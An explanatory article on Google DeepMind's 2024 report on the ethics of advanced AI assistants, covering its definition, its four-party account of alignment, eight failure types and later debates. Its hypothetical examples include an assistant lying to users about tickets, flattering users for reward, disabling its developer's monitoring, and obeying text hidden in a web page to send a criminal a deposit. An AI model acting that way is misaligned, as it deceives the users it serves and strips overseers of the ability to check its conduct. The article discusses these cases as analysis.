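# The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants: Google DeepMind's 2024 Report and Its Influence on Gemini

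## The 2024 report and what it means by an AI assistant

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* is a report on the moral and social questions raised by AI systems that plan and act for their users. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published it with Google Research in April 2024. It has 57 authors, the first three being Iason Gabriel, Arianna Manzini and Geoff Keeling. Gabriel and Manzini (2024) announced it on 19 April in a post, *The ethics of advanced AI assistants*, which called it the first systematic treatment of the subject and one of the laboratory's largest ethics foresight projects. Google was building its own assistants at the time, so the report is also a developer's account of what its products should be like.

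The report's twenty chapters, written by overlapping groups of specialists, start with the technology and move on to society. Chapters 2 to 4 define the assistant and describe how it works and what it might do. Chapters 5 to 8 cover value alignment (making an AI system act on appropriate values), user well-being, safety and malicious use. Chapters 9 to 13 cover the user's interactions with the assistant: influence, human-like design, relationships, trust and privacy. Chapters 14 to 19 cover cooperation between assistants, access, misinformation, the economy, the environment and methods of evaluation. Many of the chapters are connected by the idea that alignment is a relation among the assistant, the user, the developer and society.

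Sixteen questions guided the report. A few are about the technology, such as what separates an assistant from other kinds of AI and how capable it could become. Most are about what people should want from an assistant. Should it follow the user's instructions, or serve the user's preferences, interests or well-being? Is it wrong to make it seem human? How should assistants treat one another, and what happens to people who don't have one? The last question is what kind of testing would justify confidence that an assistant is safe. The MIT AI Risk Repository catalogues published risk frameworks. Its summary of the report, also titled *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2026), lists twenty risks from the report, ranging from misuse to job losses.

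Gabriel joined DeepMind in 2017 and in 2020 published a paper on which values AI systems should follow and how to choose them when people disagree. In 2021, DeepMind published work on the risks of language models, which produce text. The 2024 report extends both concerns to systems that can also take actions, such as sending an email or making a payment.

### The definition

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* defines an advanced AI assistant, in chapter 2, as an artificial agent that communicates in natural language and whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, in one or more domains, in line with the user's expectations.

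An *agent* perceives an environment and acts on it, with a goal and some autonomy. In the report's example, a user asks for a dinner reservation that evening. The assistant asks about cuisine and timing, checks the user's calendar, searches for restaurants, presents options, and then fills in and submits the restaurant's web form. A calculator or a translation program, by contrast, works in a predetermined way. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* does not claim that assistants have beliefs or desires. It also rejects the idea that an assistant is merely part of its user's mind, like the notebook that replaces memory for an Alzheimer's patient in a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Unlike a notebook, an assistant can do something its user never wanted, so the report treats it as a separate party whose alignment is in question.

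The *natural language* requirement means that the assistant must be able to take instructions and query them in text, speech or Braille. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* says that, in practice, only large language models are likely to be good enough at this. The requirement excludes systems such as the motion planner of a self-driving car, which helps its passenger but accepts only a restricted set of inputs.

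An assistant acts *for a user* with what the report calls bounded autonomy. The user sets the goal and the assistant works out the steps, but it should not set goals of its own. The user may be one person, a small group such as a family, or anyone who needs the service, as with a customer-service agent. The report is mostly about the first case. The clause on *domains* is broad enough to include an assistant confined to secretarial work, as long as it plans for itself within that work.

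The clause on *expectations* is the most demanding for a system. No instruction covers everything, so the assistant is supposed to avoid means that the user would find surprising, or check in before using them. How often it should check in is hard to settle. Gabriel, Keeling and Manzini, who co-wrote the report, returned to this problem with colleagues in a 2025 *Nature* article, *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*. It describes a lawyer who tells an assistant to circulate a brief for comment, and an assistant that sends it beyond the in-house team. One question beforehand would have prevented the breach, but an assistant that asks before every step doesn't save any time.

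Users' expectations are also a fairly weak standard, because new users have few and those used to flattery expect more of it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* concedes part of this in a footnote, which adds that the interests of developers and society matter too.

### Why they defined it this way

Chapter 2 spends several pages on what kind of definition this is, and the choices have consequences for the rest of the report.

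*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* defines "AI assistant" through *conceptual engineering*, which means building a concept for a purpose. Here the purpose is to mark off a class of systems that raise roughly the same ethical questions. Conceptual analysis would instead look at how people already use the term and try to extract the conditions under which it applies, but the report expresses doubt that a term so new and so loosely used has a stable meaning to extract. Mathematicians took a similar approach when they built the probability measure, which is more exact than the everyday idea of chance and more useful to a statistician. The definition can therefore depart from ordinary usage, and a good objection to it would show that it groups the wrong systems together.

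The definition is *functional* because it depends on what designers intend a system to do, even if the system fails to do it. People use "assistant" the same way for one another. A sales assistant who never recommends a product is still a sales assistant, though a poor one. Similarly, a system that sends an email its user would never have approved is still an assistant, but one that has malfunctioned, and its failure belongs in the discussion of safety. If the definition required a system to act as its user expects, this system would stop counting as an assistant when it went wrong. The drawback of the functional definition is that it relies on developers' intentions, which outsiders may know only from what a company chooses to publish.

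The definition is *non-moralised* because it doesn't require an assistant to be good for anyone. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* argues that it is too early to build moral criteria into the term while reasonable people still disagree about them. An AI that plans a fraud as its user wants therefore still counts as an assistant. That seems right for a report with a chapter on malicious use, since a moralised definition would have excluded the cases that chapter covers.

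### How a language model becomes an assistant

An AI assistant is built from a foundation model, a general-purpose model trained on a very large body of data. Language models are trained mostly on text from the internet to predict the next word. Given "Someone opened the", the model assigns a probability to "door", "chair" and the other candidates, and a sampling rule picks one. Repeating this produces sentences. The training task is not designed to make the model helpful, so developers have to adapt it.

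The simplest method is prompting, in which the developer gives the model instructions without changing its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning changes the parameters through further training, for instance on examples of good conversations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters first judge the model's outputs. A second model, the reward model, learns from those judgements to score conversations. Developers then adjust the language model's parameters so that its outputs tend to score higher. DeepMind used RLHF for Sparrow, its experimental chatbot of 2022.

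Training then depends on the reward model, which only approximates what the raters wanted. Lisa Anne Hendricks and Verena Rieser, who wrote the report's technical chapter, describe a reward model that has learned to treat the name of a social group as a sign of hate speech. It gives low scores to harmless sentences that mention the group, and the language model can get a high score with hateful sentences that leave the name out. Raters also disagree with each other. Developers frequently merge their judgments into a single "correct" answer, which can erase minority views.

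A model adapted like this can hold a conversation, but it needs tools to act. It usually reaches them through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another. A model that has learned to write such requests can read a calendar, run a search or start a payment. Memory of past interactions lets it follow a user's preferences and continue a plan beyond a single exchange. The consumer product adds further rules and safeguards. Google uses the name "Gemini" for both its models and the app that runs on them, but the two change separately. In October 2026, for example, Google began to put a new model into the existing app (Li, 2026, *Gemini app rolling out Gemini 4 Argon*).

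### Four systems against the definition

A traditional search engine doesn't meet the definition of an AI assistant, because it returns a list of links and leaves the planning and acting to the user. But *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* counts information-seeking as a kind of action, so a search product that planned its own series of queries towards a user's goal would come closer.

A voice assistant from 2015 is called an assistant and takes spoken requests, but it also fails to meet the report's definition. It matches each command to one of a set of known intents and runs steps that programmers wrote in advance, so it does no planning when it sets a timer, for example. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* classes such components as tools.

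The report is inconsistent about whether a chatbot that only answers questions is an AI assistant. Chapter 4 classifies ChatGPT and Gemini, as they were in early 2024, as "dialogue agents" separate from advanced assistants, but Chapter 3 gives both as examples of AI assistants. Chapter 4 also describes Pi, a conversational product from Inflection AI, as an early advanced assistant, though it notes that early assistants behave much like dialogue agents. Read strictly, the definition excludes a system that only talks, because the user still has to carry out whatever it suggests.

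Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions of an agent from computer science and concluded that agency comes in degrees, which makes the line less important. They grade systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions: autonomy (acting without outside direction), efficacy (causal effect on an environment, weighted by how much that environment matters), goal complexity, and generality across tasks.

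| System, as graded by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The two language models are equally general, but the one with tools and stronger reasoning scores one grade higher on every other dimension. On this account, the chatbot is a similar but weaker agent. The car scores higher than both on autonomy and efficacy but still falls outside the 2024 definition, which depends heavily on language and on service to a user. The grades are the judgement of two researchers, who say that a consistent way to measure these dimensions has yet to be developed.

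Gemini Spark, Google's current agent for consumers, meets every clause of the report's definition. Google's help page *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* describes a task as a "high-level goal", such as planning and managing a business trip to London. Spark can work through the user's email, calendar and documents, browse websites where the user is signed in, and start work at a set hour or in response to an event such as a delayed flight. When Google announced Spark in May 2026, Android Authority's *Google announces Gemini Spark to quietly run your digital life for you* reported that it would keep running in the cloud with the app closed and adapt to the user's preferences over time.

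Spark fits the definition closely even on expectations. It is designed to ask for confirmation before it sends messages, makes purchases, changes the user's data or submits web forms, which is the kind of checking in that chapter 2 describes. Google also warns that the safeguards do not remove every risk and that a user who is offline when a scheduled task runs may be unable to stop an unintended action. Spark is still an assistant under the functional definition when it makes such errors. The boundary between chatbot and agent has changed since 2024. Google was merging Spark into the main Gemini chat in October 2026, according to Li (2026), in *Gemini ‘Task’ redesign integrates Spark into the main chat app*, so a user may now move between them without leaving the app.

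### Ethics ahead of the evidence

Almost nothing like Spark was on the market when the report was written. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* calls its method "sociotechnical speculative ethics". The method is speculative because it deals with technology that often does not exist yet. It is sociotechnical because it examines the system together with the people who use it and the institutions around it. The report takes the view that a technology's moral character shows most fully at that level.

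*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* argues against waiting until the harms of assistants are certain, because by then it would probably be too late to intervene effectively, let alone to ask whether the technology should have been built in that form. Large companies were already putting assistants into platforms with billions of users, while research on how people live with fluent, general-purpose AI was scarce. The report cites David Collingridge, who wrote about the control of technology in 1980. His dilemma is that a technology is hard to change by the time its effects are clear, but while it is still easy to change, nobody knows enough about its effects to change it well. The report responds by tying its speculation to the best available evidence from computer science, psychology, economics and other fields, which narrows the range of guesses but doesn't make them certain.

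The report's forecasts of what assistants would be able to do have held up well so far. Chapter 4 describes a hypothetical scientist whose assistant summarises the literature, proposes experiments, finds a free slot in the laboratory and emails possible collaborators. Spark's listed functions now include managing a calendar and handling email. Forecasts of how such assistants will affect their users and society are much harder to check, and the success of the capability forecasts is only weak evidence that they are right.

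"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" does not expect to have foreseen every risk. Subject-matter experts wrote most of the text, with comments from outside specialists, and the report accepts that this probably left blind spots. It recommends participatory research, which would involve the people affected, and experiments to test "many of the empirical conjectures" in the report. Its list of limitations does not include Google DeepMind's commercial stake in assistants, although chapter 5 warns that economic incentives may lead developers to please users at the expense of their well-being.

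Gabriel and colleagues hoped the report would serve policymakers, academics and the public, and the first use they named was to inform the ethics and safety work of those who build and test assistants. For that use, the untested conjectures matter most, because developers need to know which of the predicted harms occur and how often. Sixteen months after the report appeared, Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues were still calling on developers to fund such research, including randomised controlled trials of how long-term use of AI agents affects people.

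## Alignment among assistant, user, developer and society

Chapter 5 of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, by Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, covers the normative part of value alignment, which concerns what values an assistant should act on and who should choose them. Chapter 7 covers most of the technical problem of making a system act on those values. Gabriel and Keeling call their view "tetradic" because it treats alignment as a relation among four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. In their view, an assistant is misaligned when it serves one party too much at another's expense, or when it does harm that benefits nobody.

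### What an assistant could align with

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book the cheapest flight to Lisbon. The cheapest ticket costs £39, but the flight lands at two in the morning and the fare excludes luggage. An assistant aligned with her *instructions* buys it, while one aligned with her *intentions* guesses that she meant the cheapest reasonable flight and pays £75 for one in the afternoon. Her *revealed preferences* are what her past choices suggest she wants, so an assistant following them might offer her a beach resort because she often clicks on pictures of beaches. Her *informed preferences* are what she would choose if she knew all the facts, including the £45 charge for a suitcase. Her *interests* are what is good for her, perhaps a night's sleep before a meeting. *Values* are what she or her society thinks is right, so if she has decided to fly less, she might want the assistant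 to suggest a video call.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, had already set out a nearly identical list and argued for principles that combine these targets systematically. In practice, developers rely heavily on preferences, and chapter 5 lists four ways this can go wrong. A preference may be too vague to act on, based on a mistake (as when the user doesn't know about the baggage charge), or harmful. It may also be *adaptive*, meaning the person has adjusted it to poor options. For example, a wheelchair user who has had several bad journeys may stop looking for trips abroad, and an assistant that learns from her searches will then stop suggesting them.

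Gabriel and Keeling offer their own formula, which they call tentative. Under it, an aligned assistant benefits its user, at the user's request and by means the user would expect. The requirement of benefit rules out an assistant that follows requests to the letter and leaves the user worse off. The requirement that the user ask protects her autonomy. It rules out an assistant that cancels her holiday to save her money without being asked, even if she should be saving. The requirement about expected means comes from the definition in chapter 2 and would rule out paying for her hotel with her employer's card.

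The formula is less useful when a request meets only some of its conditions. A user with a gambling problem may ask for a fourth weekend in Las Vegas and expect the assistant to book it, even though the trip would leave her worse off. Booking it would not count as aligned conduct, but the formula doesn't specify whether the assistant should refuse, warn her, or book the trip after warning her.

An assistant perfectly aligned with its user could still harm other people, for example by buying every seat at a concert for a ticket tout. The usual solution is a limit based on John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which would let people use AI as they wish as long as they don't harm others. Gabriel and Keeling agree that there have to be limits, and want assistants to be loyal to their users, but not too loyal. But a limit on users does not address developers, whose commercial aims may conflict with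 the interests of users and the public. A model that includes only one agent and one person or group cannot represent that conflict.

### Eight ways to fail

Each of the four parties has its own aims. The assistant's designers give it most of its goals, though it may come to pursue others. The user has preferences, interests and values, and may want something that harms other users or strangers. Developers include companies, researchers, collectives and states. They usually want to please users, but a company also needs revenue, a state has national priorities, and an independent programmer may want a reputation. Society includes users, non-users and many groups with different interests. In a footnote, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* says that "society" could also include other societies, animals, the environment and future generations, but leaves their claims for later work.

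Gabriel and Keeling classify each failure by who gains and who loses. In six of the eight types, the assistant *disproportionately favours* one party at another's expense. In the other two, called harms *simpliciter*, the user or society loses and none of the other parties gains. A hypothetical travel assistant can illustrate all eight. It has a million users, who each book one trip a year for about £500, including £200 for the flight.

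| Failure | What the travel assistant does | Who loses, and how much |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant over user | Its training rewarded bookings that users don't cancel, so it tells them falsely that refundable tickets have sold out. | 20,000 users whose plans change lose £200 each: £4 million. |
| Assistant over society | To stop users from switching to another resort, it tells them falsely that the water there is unsafe, and they repeat the claim online. | 400 hotels and cafés lose £5,000 each: £2 million. |
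| User over society | It holds five hotel rooms for each of 1,000 users on a festival weekend and cancels four of them on the last day, which saves each user £30. | 4,000 other visitors find the town full and pay £50 more to stay elsewhere: £200,000. |
| Developer over user | It ranks a £360 hotel above an equally good one at £300, because the dearer hotel pays the developer £25 more in commission. | 200,000 users lose £60 each: £12 million. |
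| Developer over society | It steers users to holiday flats in one district, at no extra cost to them, because the developer earns more on flats. Landlords stop letting to residents. | 10,000 tenants pay £40 a month more in rent: £4.8 million a year. |
| Society over user | To hinder a few smugglers, the government makes it refuse all one-way tickets. | 25,000 users pay £80 more for a return they don't need: £2 million. |
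| Harm to the user alone | It misreads dates and sends users to the airport a day late. | 2,000 users lose a £500 trip: £1 million. |
| Harm to society alone | A fault makes it send millions of repeated searches to a small railway's website, which crashes for a day. | 30,000 passengers can't buy £10 tickets: £300,000 in lost sales. |

A user who pays £60 too much for a hotel can't tell from the bill whether the cause was a commission, a goal the assistant picked up in training, or a bug. Each cause needs a different remedy (a new business model, new training, or a repair), and only the developer has the records that would show which one is needed. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats this lack of information as a source of misalignment in its own right. He describes three axes of misalignment. A system's objective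 may miss what people actually want, the people who depend on it may be unable to see or verify what it does, and the people it affects may want different things. On his account, a system with a faultless objective can still be misaligned if nobody can check what it does. Gabriel and Keeling's list shows who gains and who loses, but a developer or regulator would need something like LaCroix's axes to work out why the loss happened and why nobody noticed.

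Software such as the travel assistant doesn't enjoy a high score, so it is odd to say that it gains at anyone's expense. Gabriel and Keeling need only the weaker claim that a system can pursue a goal nobody wanted it to have. LaCroix, who holds that an AI has no inherent values, would attribute the lie about refundable tickets to a badly specified objective. TNW's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*, a summary of a *Guardian* profile, reports that Gabriel uses the term "social reward hacking" for an assistant that flatters its user because its training was meant to make it pleasing. Such flattery is harder to classify because the assistant gets its reward and the developer may get a loyal customer, so it could count as favouring either of them over the user.

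An assistant is misaligned only if it "disproportionately" favours one party over another. A £5 booking fee favours the developer at the user's expense, but hardly anyone would call that misalignment. Adding up the money isn't enough to decide what is disproportionate. On the festival weekend, users save £30,000 between them while other visitors lose £200,000, which looks plainly unfair. The ban on one-way tickets costs users £2 million, but it might still be justified if it prevented a bombing. Gabriel and Keeling think that an intuitive sense of proportion will often be enough, and that harder cases depend on principles with public support.

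The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants also predicts that some of these failures will happen unless developers make a serious effort to prevent them. A company that tunes its assistant to please users may profit even more if they become dependent on it. It may also put users ahead of non-users, especially where the harm to non-users is spread thinly. In the travel example, the 2,000 stranded users will complain and leave, which gives the developer a reason to fix the dates. The tenants aren't users, so they can't leave, and they probably don't know that an assistant affected their rent. The prediction is based on incentives, and chapter 5 doesn't estimate how often each failure occurs.

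Fraud by outsiders fits the list badly. Suppose a criminal hides text in a hotel's web page that makes the assistant send a £300 deposit to the criminal's account. Under the body of chapter 5, this would count simply as harm to the user, because it favours neither the assistant, the developer nor society. But the chapter's conclusion describes the same failure as harm that benefits nobody else, and here the criminal benefits. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (2024) presents a mathematical model that handles such cases better. It covers a population of people and AI agents, in which an AI may be aligned with an adversary instead of its owner. Any two agents can also be aligned on one problem and misaligned on another. The travel assistant might serve its user well on price and badly on privacy, which a single verdict of "aligned" would hide.

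### Claims missing from the list

There are twelve possible pairings in which one of the four parties (assistant, user, developer and society) gains at another's expense. Chapter 5 lists the six in which the user or society loses, and omits those in which the developer or the assistant does.

Gabriel and Keeling do not count favouring the user over the developer as misalignment. Their example is an assistant with strong privacy protections, which users value but which keep useful data from the developer. The product may fail as a business, but they see no ethical failure in that and describe such an assistant as "value-aligned but not commercially viable". A footnote adds that society might then have to find other ways to encourage such technology. Similarly, a developer whose travel assistant always showed the £300 hotel first would lose £5 million in extra commission, but it has no moral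 claim to that money.

The reasoning is sound for lost profits, but developers have other claims too. Suppose 500 users each talk the assistant into a £200 refund they have no right to. This fraud costs the developer £100,000 and also wrongs it. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) includes the developer's interests, duties and attitude to risk in alignment, because users, developers and AI systems share responsibility for what an agent does. A developer who may have to answer for a user's reckless booking has a reasonable claim to limit it. Gabriel and Keeling could reply that fraud breaks rules that protect everyone, so an assistant that grants the refunds already favours the user over society. That would cover the refunds, but only by treating the developer as an ordinary member of society.

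*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* does not discuss an assistant that favours itself over its developer, for instance by switching off the developer's monitoring to protect its score. Under the report's list, this counts as misalignment only once it harms a user or society. Developers have good reason to treat it as a failure sooner, because they would use monitoring to find the other kinds of misalignment.

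### Whether the assistant has claims of its own

Gabriel and Keeling also explain why they omit a second case, favouring the user over the assistant. A user might ignore the travel assistant's suggestions and use it to write limericks, which would frustrate its goal of completing bookings. They hold that this doesn't matter morally as long as it harms nobody else, because only parties with moral standing have claims, and the assistant lacks that standing. In a footnote, they mention a separate debate about when artificial agents might acquire moral standing, and assume that the assistants in the report do not have it.

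Without that assumption, the list would need more entries, because users, developers and society could each wrong an assistant by favoring their own interests too heavily over its interests. For example, a developer who retrained an assistant to want something else might owe it a justification.

Gabriel returned to the subject two years later with Adam Bales, also of Google DeepMind. *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* (Bales and Gabriel, 2026), a preprint dated 15 June, starts from the possibility that people will disagree deeply about whether any AI system is conscious. Some may form emotional bonds with an AI and come to believe that it is conscious, while others find the idea absurd. Bales and Gabriel argue that continuing public deliberation has to play a central role in handling this disagreement. It might produce an overlapping consensus, in which people agree on how to treat AI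 systems while still disagreeing about consciousness, or compromises that give every side something. They concede that deliberation is slow and hard to sustain, and suggest that mutual respect and what they call "democratic hope" can support it.

Bales and Gabriel's argument does not require anyone to accept that assistants are conscious, so it doesn't refute the assumption in chapter 5, but it does make that assumption harder to simply stipulate. Chapter 5 requires that the principles of alignment be justifiable to people with different viewpoints. If some of those people sincerely believe that assistants can suffer, they and their fellow citizens have to settle together whether an assistant has claims. The assumption was a reasonable way to limit the scope of a report in 2024, but a developer can't treat it as fixed in an account that depends on public endorsement.

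*AI Consciousness Will Divide Society* cites recent data showing that both experts and the public are already split over whether AI could be conscious. Will, Mitch and colleagues, who write the *Digital Minds Newsletter*, described several examples of the disagreement in June 2026. Pope Leo XIV wrote in an encyclical that AI systems don't undergo experiences. After talking to Anthropic's model Claude for three days, the biologist Richard Dawkins declared that it is conscious. Anthropic, which assesses the welfare of its new models, said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.8 is a moral patient, a being that matters morally for its own sake. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the model seemed to have learned how to respond to welfare assessments, which would make its answers poor evidence. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that no available test can settle whether an AI is conscious,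 so science is unlikely to resolve the disagreement soon.

A compromise might consist of small precautions. The developer of the travel assistant could let it end conversations with abusive users and accept the loss of a few bookings. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) objects that a sentient AI could deserve much more, and that even a small precaution is wasted if the AI isn't sentient. Both points are true, but a sceptic can accept a small waste for the sake of agreement, and someone who worries that the AI is sentient gets some protection for it.

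Such a compromise is harder when the precautions interfere with alignment. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that if people create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely difficult to align them without mistreating them. Developers align an assistant by shaping its goals, and they would need to justify doing so if the assistant had interests of its own. Chapter 5 assumes that assistants have no claims of their own, so it gives no guidance on how to weigh such claims against those of users.

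### The case against "helpful, honest and harmless"

Researchers at Anthropic, led by Amanda Askell, proposed in 2021 that assistants should be helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant answers harmless questions efficiently, asks relevant follow-up questions and redirects ill-informed requests. An honest assistant gives accurate information, including about itself, and doesn't pretend to have feelings. A harmless assistant avoids causing offence or giving dangerous help, and takes care with sensitive subjects. Askell and colleagues based this proposal on a theory in which human interests are what ultimately matter, and honesty matters because it serves them.

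Gabriel and Keeling say the framework has worked well for chatbots, some of which had failed badly without it. Microsoft's Tay, for example, quickly learned from its users to make racist remarks. But Gabriel and Keeling consider the framework inadequate for assistants that act in the world.

The mildest objection to the "helpful, honest, harmless" standard is that it is incomplete. Its examples don't cover every harm that a language model can cause, as Askell and colleagues acknowledged, and assistants will add others. Some of these build up over months of use, and some fall on people who have no assistant. Developers can add new harms to "harmless" as they discover them, but the one word then has to cover nearly everything on Gabriel and Keeling's list. Raters also have to be able to judge it. A person who scores single replies can spot an insult, but can't see from one reply that 10,000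 tenants are paying more rent.

The framework also treats conflicts between one person's interests as superficial, as if the assistant could always serve some balance of them, but it doesn't define an interest. If a good life consists of several things, such as health, education and happiness, then serving one may set back another. If the user takes a cheap overnight flight, she saves £60 but loses a night's sleep. The assistant can ask which she prefers, and for one flight that is enough. Asking works less well over the long term because, as *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) points out, prolonged interaction with an AI can change a person's goals, judgement and identity. After a year in which weekend trips took ten seconds to book, the user may want more of them than she otherwise would have, in which case her answers will partly reflect the assistant's effect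 on her.

Conflicts between people are a more serious problem. Suppose that a user asks the travel assistant where her former partner is staying, and it can find out. A helpful and honest answer would reveal the location of someone who never agreed to share it. Gabriel and Keeling doubt that the assistant should weigh the user's benefit against the other person's loss, because privacy is often considered a right, and rights are not meant to be traded off in that way. The assistant also cannot simply be impartial, since people expect their own assistant to take their side to some degree.

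*Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) defends the framework by letting the order of the three qualities depend on the context. Harmlessness would presumably come first in the case of the former partner. This is a good answer to the complaint that the three qualities conflict, but someone still has to decide the order. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) uses two training datasets of human judgements, hh-rlhf and PKU-SafeRLHF, to show that raters already rank principles implicitly when they pick the better response. It argues that current methods give raters too much discretion and too little scrutiny. An explicit order would at least let other people see and dispute the choice.

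Gabriel and Keeling also call the framework "relatively flat" because it barely addresses justice, compassion, beauty or truth as things that matter for their own sake. Suppose a user asks whether she overpaid for a holiday she has already taken. She did, by £80, and can't get the money back. A lie would please her and harm nobody. If honesty matters only because it serves people's interests, the lie is wrong only if it does damage later. A defender can reply that an assistant with a million users would almost certainly lose their trust if it habitually told such lies, so honesty still serves people's interests. Gabriel and Keeling accept that the objection can be overstated, since interests can be broad, and that interests are a better guide than revealed preferences when users are misinformed or malicious. The objection has more force for animals and the environment, whose claims may have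 little to do with human interests.

Finally, the framework's legitimacy is in question because a company chose its three qualities, sensible as they are. Gabriel (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, the abstract of a talk on his later work with Keeling, goes further and calls the justification for the framework "of the wrong kind". In chapter 5, Gabriel and Keeling want principles that come from a fair process and that people with different views can endorse. A defender can point out that developers have to train their models on something before such a process exists, and that few people object to honesty. The defender might add that the public did not choose the four-party account either, since two Google researchers wrote it. Gabriel and Keeling present that account as a framework for public deliberation, not a substitute for it, but until that deliberation happens, developers who use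 it are also relying on their own judgement.

### Is it enough to avoid all eight?

Gabriel and Keeling say that an assistant that avoids all eight failures is "potentially" aligned. They regard it as an open question whether removing harm amounts to promoting good, but say that most researchers would consider avoiding them necessary for alignment, if not sufficient.

A travel assistant that politely declined every request wouldn't favour or strand anyone. It would pass the list but fail the formula earlier in the same chapter, under which an aligned assistant benefits its user. Withheld help could be counted as a harm, but then someone would have to decide how much help the user could have expected. If the assistant finds a trip for £520 when a similar one costs £500, it isn't clear that it has harmed the user by £20. It is simpler to keep the formula as a separate requirement.

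*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) argues that the developer of an assistant in long-term use becomes a fiduciary, someone such as a trustee who has discretion over another person's important interests and has undertaken to act for them. The developer controls the system, and users come to rely on it without being able to check how it works. The undertaking comes from the design, which presents the assistant as acting for the user. On this view, the developer owes its users loyalty, care, good faith and candour, and can wrong them by breaching these duties even if no one is harmed.

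Suppose the travel assistant ranks hotels by commission, and for one user the hotel with the highest commission is also the best value. She loses nothing, so the assistant has not favoured the developer at her expense. But the developer has a conflict of interest that she would want to know about, and on Lange's view this is already a breach of loyalty. The remedies he draws from fiduciary law are to eliminate the conflict, neutralise it or stop the activity.

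Whether developers are fiduciaries is debatable. Legal scholars have argued for years over a similar proposal for digital services in general, and a company's terms of service may deny that it has undertaken to act in the user's interests. Lange replies that the law typically recognises undertakings made through conduct even when a contract disavows them. But ranking hotels by commission is a fault even if developers are not fiduciaries, because the same ranking could lead the user to overpay on her next trip. Gabriel and Keeling could account for this fault by treating exposure to unfair treatment, as well as the loss itself, as coming at the user's expense.

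Another difficulty with treating the list as necessary is that, in the body of chapter 5, any amount of harm to the user that favours nobody else makes an assistant misaligned. The error with dates affected 2,000 users out of a million, or 0.2%, and any real product will have some errors. The chapter's conclusion allows some tolerance by putting "disproportionately" in front of all eight failures, but when a harm benefits nobody, there is no gain to compare it with.

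LaCroix's question, whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and at what cost, is easier to apply here. One way to answer it is to compare the harm with the cost of preventing it. The developer has no excuse for letting users lose £1 million to an error that a £50,000 check would have caught. But if the last few errors would take years of testing to remove, many users might reasonably prefer an assistant that occasionally fails, with the developer paying for the flights they miss.

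## Who decides what counts as a fair balance

Some failures are so lopsided that people can object to them without a theory of fairness. In *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed Gabriel and Shannon Vallor, a University of Edinburgh philosopher who co-wrote the report but does not work for Google. Vallor imagined a user asking for a quiet restaurant for her anniversary and the assistant making 50 fake bookings to keep the other tables empty.

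Commissions are harder to judge. Suppose the travel assistant's £25 commission came from a hotel that cost the user only £10 more than a similar one. Some people will consider this a normal way to pay for a free service, and others will consider it a betrayal of the user, even if they agree on the facts. Someone has to decide what is proportionate before the word "disproportionately" can be applied here. Gabriel and Keeling want that decision to be based on principles from a fair process.

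### From disagreement to a fair process

Their argument in chapter 5 can be set out in four steps:

1. The claims of users, developers and society conflict, so an assistant can't satisfy all of them in full.
2. Reasonable people disagree about values, and so about how much weight each claim deserves.
3. Nobody may simply impose their own values on everyone else.
4. The balance must therefore follow principles that come from a fair process and that people with different values can publicly endorse.

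The argument depends mainly on the ban on imposing values. Without it, a developer could accept that people disagree and still follow its own view. One way around the argument would be to let each user choose her assistant's values. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, favours something close to this, in which society sets broad limits and users choose freely within them. That works for personal preferences such as window seats, but somebody still has to set the limits.

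Gabriel had made most of this case in 2020. He began by doubting what he called the "simple thesis", that engineers can solve the technical problem of alignment first and add whatever values they like later. Training that maximises a reward fits utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total happiness, better than it fits theories that forbid violating rights even to increase that total. The choice of method may therefore favour some values over others. Developers also cannot avoid choosing values by having a system learn them from human behaviour, because they would have to decide whose behaviour it should learn from, and those people could be wrong.

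Gabriel argued against trying to find the correct moral theory and build it into AI, because every leading theory in Western philosophy either has implications that seem plainly wrong or leaves too much undecided. He added that even if one of them were true, its supporters could not expect to convince everyone by evidence and argument. In this he followed the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that free people will always have a variety of reasonable but conflicting beliefs about how to live. Gabriel concluded that the problem of alignment is "political not metaphysical".

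Gabriel and Keeling developed the idea in *A Matter of Principle? AI Alignment as the Fair Treatment of Claims*, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025, according to Keeling's PhilPeople page. They now argue that AI should be aligned with the principles a fair process produces. In an abstract of the paper, Gabriel extends his complaint about "helpful, honest and harmless" to aligning AI with the user's intentions. He says neither approach takes seriously the need to justify a system to the people it affects. For example, a tenant whose rent has risen has no reason to care that the assistant did what a tourist intended. Gabriel also claims that fair processes would generate "a complete set" of principles. For a talk in Oxford in January 2025, he claimed only "a fuller set", which is easier to defend because no process can anticipate every request.

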